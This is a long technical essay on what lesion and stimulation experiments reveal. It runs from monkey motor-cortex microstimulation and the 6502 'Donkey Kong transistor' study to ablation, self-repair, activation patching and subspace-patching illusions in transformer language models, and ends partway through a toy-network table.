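A train of electrical pulses at 200 per second delivers one every five milliseconds. In *Hijacking Cortical Motor Output with Repetitive Microstimulation*, Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2011) argue that the activity this produces replaces the neurons' natural activity rather than adding to it.

Muscle activity can help distinguish the two possibilities. If stimulation adds to the natural signal, it should produce a stronger contraction in a muscle the monkey is already using. If it replaces the natural signal, the contraction should be about the same whatever the muscle was doing before. Griffin and colleagues recorded from the forelimb muscles of two monkeys and concluded that replacement explained the results better. One likely mechanism is that the current excites the long output fibres of neurons, and some of the resulting impulses travel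 backwards and cancel natural impulses coming the other way.

This matters for the map because a hijacked motor cortex could still bring the arm to a consistent posture. Muscles behave a little like springs, and an arm pulled by two opposing springs settles where their forces balance. Suppose the current makes the biceps pull the elbow towards a bend of 140° with a stiffness of 2, and the triceps pull it towards 20° with a stiffness of 1. At an angle *θ* the net pull is 2(140 − *θ*) + (20 − *θ*), which is zero at 100°. An elbow that starts at 30° will bend to 100°, and one that starts at 130° will straighten to the same angle. Constant activity in the same two muscles can therefore produce a consistent final posture even if the brain doesn't represent that posture.

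Graziano and colleagues found a result that this simple model does not explain. They stimulated one site with a shorter burst while holding the monkey's arm either straight or bent, and recorded the muscles' activity. With the arm straight, the current activated the biceps and relaxed the triceps. With the arm bent, it activated the triceps and left the biceps unchanged. The muscle response therefore depended on the arm's position, as expected if the site specified a final posture. But this result came from a single site, and spinal reflexes, which respond to how far each muscle is stretched, might also have contributed.

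Experiments on anaesthetised cats support the mechanical account. Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, found that 50-millisecond and 500-millisecond bursts activated the same muscles. Capaday's interpretation is that longer stimulation keeps these muscles active for longer, which determines the path of the paw, rather than giving the cortex time to carry out a planned movement.

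Graziano answers such doubts by pointing to how closely the evoked movements match natural ones. When the current brought a monkey's hand to its mouth, the hand sped up and slowed down smoothly, as it did when the monkey fed itself. The coordination of fingers, wrist, elbow, shoulder and jaw also seems unlikely to arise by chance. This is good evidence that the current acts through circuits that normally coordinate these parts, but weaker evidence about what the stimulated site itself normally does, because circuits further down, including those in the spinal cord, could supply some of the coordination.

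Recordings from the same sites before stimulation are more informative. At one site, the neurons responded when something touched the monkey's left arm or when the monkey saw an object approach that arm. Stimulation there pulled the arm behind the monkey's back. At another, the neurons responded to touches and objects near the left temple, and stimulation made the monkey shut its left eye, turn its head away and thrust out a hand. At all 50 sites where Graziano and colleagues found such responses, stimulation evoked a movement suited to protecting the same part of the body. The neurons responded to touch and sight without any current, so hijacking cannot explain the match. But the recordings do not show that these neurons normally trigger the defensive movement, and they cover only one zone of the map.

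Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues made a similar comparison for muscle synergies, groups of muscles that tend to act together, in *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (2014). They report that neurons preferentially encode the evoked synergies during ordinary behaviour too. Graziano has also cited studies that used chemicals, light, recordings of single neurons and observations of monkeys' natural behaviour. The recordings and observations are especially useful because they involve no artificial activation.

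The two sides disagree less than the word "hijacking" suggests, because the current could replace the cortex's normal signals, as Griffin and colleagues argue, while the artificial signals still reach muscles through connections the monkey uses every day. Evidence from natural behaviour supports the claim that the motor cortex groups muscles into useful combinations and, in places, links them to relevant sights and touches. It gives less support to the claim that half a second of constant current reproduces what the cortex does when a monkey decides to eat. Researchers who steer a neural network face much the same question about whether the text it produces shows what the network normally does.

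### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knew the right answer in advance in any of these experiments. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console of the 1970s and 1980s. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run the original games.

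Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours. They "lesioned" one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated machine could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

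(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) A neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might conclude from the 186 transistors that the chip has some for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Space Invaders*. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use. A transistor can be essential to just one game because only that game happens to need its operation before the first frame.

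If one transistor were needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another only for *Space Invaders*, they would form a perfect double dissociation. The chip cannot relearn, and its transistors do not adjust to lost input, so recovery cannot explain the result. The lesion data are accurate, but it is a mistake to conclude that a part is specialised for a behaviour because the behaviour depends on it.

Jonas and Kording "lesioned" each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. In a brain, this would be closer to constantly stimulating a cell than to removing it. Switching each transistor permanently off might have given different counts.

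Analyses of recordings made without disrupting the chip also produced misleading artefacts. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular images, but none of the five examples shown was directly related to brightness. Different areas of the chip had their own rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

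A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisy, vary in type and have far more inputs than transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason for caution about generalising. But they argue that many of them make the chip easier to study, and ask why methods that fail on a simple processor should work on a brain.

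That argument has limits. A processor is built to run any program, so its parts are unusually unspecialised, and *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* mainly in its software. Brains may divide their work more by region. A single transistor is also a poor match for a brain region, which contains many cells. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that damaging a larger part, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, although they would not call that understanding. Their experiment shows that a clean lesion result can suggest a specialisation that does not exist, but not how often this happens in brains.

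It also suggests how to make lesions more informative. If the researchers had made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, they would have learned much more about where the chip does arithmetic by finding the transistors whose loss stopped that operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation like this, because even a simple task requires an animal to see, attend, remember and move.

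## What does removing part of a neural network measure?

Anyone who ablates part of a neural network has to choose how to disable it, as Jonas and Kording did with their transistors. Later layers take the part's output as input, so the researcher must replace that output with another value, and the part can look essential or irrelevant depending on the value chosen.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's state separately. The MLP is made up of simple units called neurons. Researchers ablate single neurons, heads, MLPs or whole layers.

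### What to put in the gap

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x. Let M(x) be the network's ordinary output, and M(x, a) its output when the researcher sets the component to a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the effect of an ablation as

Δ = the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the inputs x of a task,

where L is a measure of how much two outputs differ. The common types of ablation differ in the value of a.

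| Type of ablation | Replacement value a |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average of A over the task's inputs |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is another input chosen at random |
| Optimal | The constant that makes Δ as small as possible |
| Counterfactual | A(x*), where x* matches x except in one relevant detail |

Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching. It preserves the information x and x* share, whereas the other four replacements contain no information about the current input.

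Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Their example is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI, in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Suppose one head normally signals that "Mary" appears twice. Replacing its output removes this signal, and Li and Janson call this removal deletion. If the replacement comes from a sentence in which "John" appears twice, the later layers also receive a false signal that "John" appears twice in the original sentence. Li and Janson call this spoofing. The false signal may make the network treat the original sentence like a different one, or it may conflict with the other signals and produce a state that never arose in training.

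### Three small networks

Suppose that a network's output is x + 2·ReLU(4 − h), and the component h equals 5 on every input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(4 − 5) is 0 and the output is x. Zero ablation sets h to 0, which turns the second term into 2·ReLU(4) and adds 8 to the output. Mean ablation sets h to its mean, which is 5, and changes nothing.

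Both measurements are accurate. The component carries no information about the input, since it never varies, but h must stay at 4 or above to keep the second term switched off. The 8 is the strength of that second term, which contributes nothing on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who reported it as h's normal contribution would be reporting an artefact.

Mean ablation can go wrong too. Suppose the output is h², and h is +1 or −1 equally often, so the output is always 1. The mean of h is 0, a value h never takes, so mean ablation changes the output from 1 to 0. Resampling replaces h with +1 or −1, so the output stays 1.

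In the third network, the output is max(a, b), the larger of two components, and both equal 1. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1 because b is still 1, and the same is true in reverse. The output falls to 0 only when both are set to 0. Lesion studies had the same problem with the two brain structures that can each move the eyes. No choice of replacement value solves this problem, because the mistake is removing the components one at a time.

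### How much of the damage is spoofing?

A variant of the second network shows how to separate deletion from spoofing. Suppose the output is h × k, where k always equals h, so the output is again always 1. Resampling h alone makes it differ from k half the time, and the output is then −1. If L is the squared difference, the errors are 0 and 4 equally often, and Δ is 2. Setting h to 0 instead makes every output 0 and every error 1, and no other constant gives a lower average error. Losing the information in h therefore accounts for 1 of the 2. The other 1 comes from the misleading values that resampling supplied, even though h ordinarily takes each of those values.

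Li and Janson prove that this works in general. If a replacement carries no information about the input, choosing it at random amounts to choosing among constants, which on average cannot do better than the best constant. Any damage beyond what optimal ablation causes must therefore be spoofing.

Among the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Resampling also did more damage than mean ablation, probably because a value from another sentence is more likely to conflict with the rest of the current sentence.

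Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Researchers find the constant by trial and adjustment, much as they train a network, and it may be a value the component never produces. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing can remain, because any value might convey some information to the later layers. The result is best read as an estimate of how well the rest of the network can perform without the component's information. The measured drop in performance can be much smaller than the component's normal contribution.

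### Later layers that compensate

In 2023 and 2024, researchers measured how much a network's response to an ablation can hide the ablated component's contribution. Because a transformer's final state is a sum, they can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the next token in an undisturbed run. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the component and let every later layer respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

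McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, often found the opposite. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

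Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads and ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

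Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, and the prediction improved without the head. Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem for researchers looking only for the most important components, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out anyway. It is a larger problem for researchers judging borderline components or measuring how much a component contributes.

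### Why networks seem to repair themselves

Some self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a scaling factor that is proportional to the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component responds, then

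change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component has compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. In one head that they chose because it showed the effect well, zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on every token they examined, and resampling did so on 91% of them.

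A second cause is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. The head's direct effect is 1, but if a researcher ablates it, the neuron has nothing to cancel and the logit falls by only 0.3. The missing 0.7 counts as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped cancelling the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of this kind of self-repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

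More recent evidence suggests that cancellation is part of how many networks normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in undisturbed runs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

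If a layer routinely cancels part of the previous layer's output, ablating the previous layer also removes the cancellation, which looks like self-repair. The cancellation is already present in the undisturbed network, and the ablation only reveals it. But cancellation cannot explain every case of self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where other researchers had already found self-repair.

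Some heads do seem to take over a task when researchers ablate another head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by successive correction, each reducing whatever error the earlier ones have left. If an early head does the job, a later head that can do the same job has no error left to correct, but ablating the early head leaves that error in place. This would explain why some heads contribute less when researchers feed their own output back to them. It fits other heads poorly, such as those that detect repeated sequences, which don't seem to have substitutes.

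None of this explains why training would prepare a network for damage that never occurs in use. An early suggestion was dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it. They speculate that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

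### Circuits that score above 100%

Researchers often test a circuit, a small subset of the network that supposedly performs a task, by ablating everything outside it at once and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. This score is called faithfulness. In the IOI task, it is the logit difference between the right and wrong names with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the full network's logit difference.

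Kevin Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit, which they had mapped by hand in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated individual connections instead of whole components, used resampled activations instead of mean activations, and ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit was supposed to be inactive. Some versions gave scores above 100%, as though the circuit worked better than the whole network, and others below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

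The score also depended on whether the researcher averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit, and that a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while differing from it on many prompts.

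Measurement error alone can't explain the disagreement, because it occurs even in a network whose mechanism is known. The tool Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. In the resulting transformer, a connection from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries each character's position. The tenth character is in the tenth position in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential.

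Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found with zero ablation as the right answer and had given lower scores to three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test individual connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, each method recovered that circuit perfectly. The connection belongs in the circuit if working out the position is part of the task, which the experimenter has to decide.

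Li and Janson think spoofing made the hand-mapped IOI circuit look worse than it was. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, a computer search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than the hand-mapped one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Their explanation is plausible, but optimal ablation is also a lenient test. Researchers fit its constants to the task, so the constants can supply anything that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

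### When the effect depends on everything else

Activation patching compares two runs of a network, usually a "clean" run that gives the right answer and a "corrupted" run on an altered input. Researchers can put a component's corrupted state into the clean run, called noising, or its clean state into the corrupted run, called denoising. The two methods do not necessarily measure the same thing.

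The third small network shows that they are not. Suppose that a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Noising a leaves the output, max(a, b), at 1, so a seems to have no effect, but denoising a raises the output from 0 to 1, so a seems to account for the whole change.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect measured by noising equals the effect measured by denoising plus an interaction:

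interaction = Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted),

where Y is the output of each run. For max(a, b), this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0, or −1. For min(a, b), which needs both components, noising has an effect of 1 and denoising has none, and the interaction is +1. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the network is in its clean state, and a positive one means that it matters more.

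The interaction tends to grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted states. Suppose the output is (m + r)², where m is the component and r is everything that bypasses it. If the two inputs differ by d in m and by e in r, the interaction is 2de, which rises from 0.02 when d and e are both 0.1 to 18 when both are 3. If the output were m + r, there would be no interaction at any distance. In general, the interaction cannot exceed the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in what bypasses it, times the greatest curvature of the later computation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted states, the interaction grew roughly linearly.

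This affects which components researchers consider important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. When the corrupted IOI prompt used three unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

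One head that copies the correct name had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Conversely, denoising shows almost no effect for most of the heads that detect a repeated name, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect.

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Whether those heads help or harm performance therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

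Joint ablations also show which "backup" heads actually act as backups. One such head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the main name-copying heads. But three others, which closely resemble the main heads, had about the same effect in both cases because they were already copying names in the intact network.

### Current advice

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda advised researchers to avoid zero ablation and to hold the scaling factor fixed. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying models that score answers, warns that patching, and zero ablation in particular, can produce off-distribution states. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using clean and corrupted inputs that differ in a controlled way. It also suggests dividing the effect of a patch by the full gap between the two runs, so that a score of 1 means the patch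 restored the whole behaviour.

Close pairs of inputs keep interactions small, but they can hide components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the IOI prompt, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agreed, but four heads that respond to repetition fell out of the top 26. One of them had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. A researcher may therefore need a distant pair to find such heads and a close pair to measure others while keeping interactions small.

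Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large interaction is a sign that the result depends on the prompt or on other components, and it shows where joint ablations are worth running. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ possible subsets.

Path patching can help explain an interaction once researchers have found it. In path patching, they change what one component sends to a single later component and leave its other connections unchanged. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this can distinguish a head that acts only through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head strengthens or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

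Keeping the patched state realistic is sensible but does not guarantee a sound conclusion. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce off-distribution states, and argues that the harm depends on the claim being made. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether an intervention succeeded through a hidden pathway.

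### Which claims each ablation can support

| Ablation | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The behaviour depends on the component's output, including any part that never varies | The component carries information about the input |
| Mean | If the effect is small, the rest of the network can manage with the component's average output | If the effect is large, the lost information caused it |
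| Resample | If the effect is small, the rest of the network can manage without the right value for this input | If the effect is large, its size is the component's normal contribution |
| Counterfactual | The component carries some of the difference between two matched inputs | The component does nothing else, or matters equally on other inputs |
| Optimal | The rest of the network can do at least this well without the component's information | The intact network uses the component only this much |

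A small effect under any of these methods is weak evidence that the intact network does not use a component, because a substitute may be present or a later layer may have compensated. Measuring the component's direct effect in an undisturbed run and ablating it together with its likely substitutes can expose both problems. A large effect does not show what the component computes, as with the transistors that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*.

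## When does an intervention succeed through a pathway the network never uses?

Removing a component shows at best that the network needs something from it. To find out what the component represents, researchers usually replace part of its state with the matching part from another run and check whether the output changes as they predicted. A correct prediction is better evidence than damage, because many changes can break a network but few make it give one particular wrong answer. Even so, the replacement may have produced that answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The experiment would then be poor evidence about how the network normally works.

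### Patching a single direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher saves one component's state while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps retrieve landmarks' locations.

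A component's state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single concept may occupy only a small share of it. Many researchers think that networks represent a concept as a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of activations. To find a state's value along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The researcher can then patch that value alone:

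new state = base state + (*p*(source) − *p*(base)) × *v*.

The base run is the one the researcher changes, and the source run supplies the replacement. The direction *v* is scaled to length 1, and *p* is a state's value along it. The part of the state at right angles to *v* stays the same.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way of finding *v*. It has five steps:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables. For the IOI task, the program might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then pick the other name.
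2. The researcher chooses pairs of prompts. For each pair, the program gives the answer the base prompt should get if one variable took its value from the source prompt.
3. A learned map, usually a rotation, rewrites the network's state in new coordinates. The researcher copies one or more coordinates from the source state into the base state, reverses the map and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent, the gradual adjustment also used to train networks, changes the map until the outputs match the program's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
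5. The researcher tries the map on new pairs. The share of outputs that match the predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The map has to be fairly simple, because a powerful enough non-linear map might match any network to any program. But even with a simple map, DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the output and doesn't require the network to reach that output in its usual way.

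### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

A patch along a direction works only if the direction's value differs between the two runs and later layers respond to the change. In a genuine representation, the same direction has both properties. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a patch can also work along the sum of two unrelated directions that have one property each. The causally disconnected direction varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but later layers would respond if it did.

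Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit, because the first is disconnected and the second is dormant.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Now suppose the patch is instead along the sum of the first two units, where *v* is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source and base values along *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1, which is also 5. The third unit still holds the base input. The output changed because the patch activated the second unit, which is always 0 in normal operation,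 by an amount that depends on the difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Earlier work on the IOI task had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to determine which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes almost nothing. The researchers used DAS to look for name position in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it, then measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

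| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, most of the patch's effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers also patched a direction in the residual stream, where every direction has some effect on later layers. Removing the part that does not affect three of the name-copying heads barely changed the result.

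DAS also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. A random MLP has not learned to track names, so DAS can succeed in a layer that has no relevant mechanism. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the main result, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence patterns from the training prompts.

Patching the residual stream is safer than patching an MLP because everything that earlier layers have computed at a given token must pass through the residual stream. Information can bypass an MLP, so a patch there can add a second signal to the existing one.

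The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the output weights of one MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the effect. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

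### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the faithful direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel out, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, so only 20% of the effect survives.

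This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is scaled up to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because the network has only one output and both directions leave a remainder that points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can separate different directions.

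Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". Activations vary with the input in many directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. They add that the three-unit network can just as well be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, where the suspicious direction carries the first *x* and another direction cancels it. Patching the first direction from a source input *x*′, but not the second, gives *x*′ − *x* + *x* = *x*′.

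Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. For real models, they think it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel perfectly. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because training cannot have put a pair of name signals in a random layer.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues, who had reached about 85% in earlier work on another model, regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2 is usually much more confident than that on the IOI task. Its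 average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that difference reduces the ratio to about 6.5, so a few such patches together could change the answer.

Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to change the network's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" for that one pair, and many directions could probably do this without representing where anything is.

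Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got similar results, with an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced where the information appears, and found an accuracy of about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, which suggests the heads carry the information jointly. Both groups therefore accept the finding about the residual stream, and neither would conclude that the MLP represents name position.

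### Why swapped states leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues explain why such interventions so often produce off-distribution states. Suppose a layer has two activations and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

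The same thing happens with almost any other shape, given enough swaps. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, the only exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others' values, but the activations of a trained network are usually correlated.

Grant and colleagues then compared language models' natural states with states altered by three methods: DAS, adding the average difference between two groups of states, and rewriting states with a sparse autoencoder. For each method, the difference between altered and natural states was larger than the difference between two sets of natural states. They stress that this difference alone does not make results from these methods wrong.

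Some divergence is harmless because the later layers respond as they would to a natural state. This happens when the change lies in a direction they ignore, or when they respond only to a value's sign. In the second case, a patch that changes the value from 2 to 5 might create a combination that never occurs naturally without affecting anything that follows. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher's claim depends on that pathway being inactive. How the patch works matters to someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answers, but may not matter to someone who only wants to control them.

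### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious case with a network that sorts states into class A and class B. A state has four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and feeds three hidden units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*b* − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

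| State | (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

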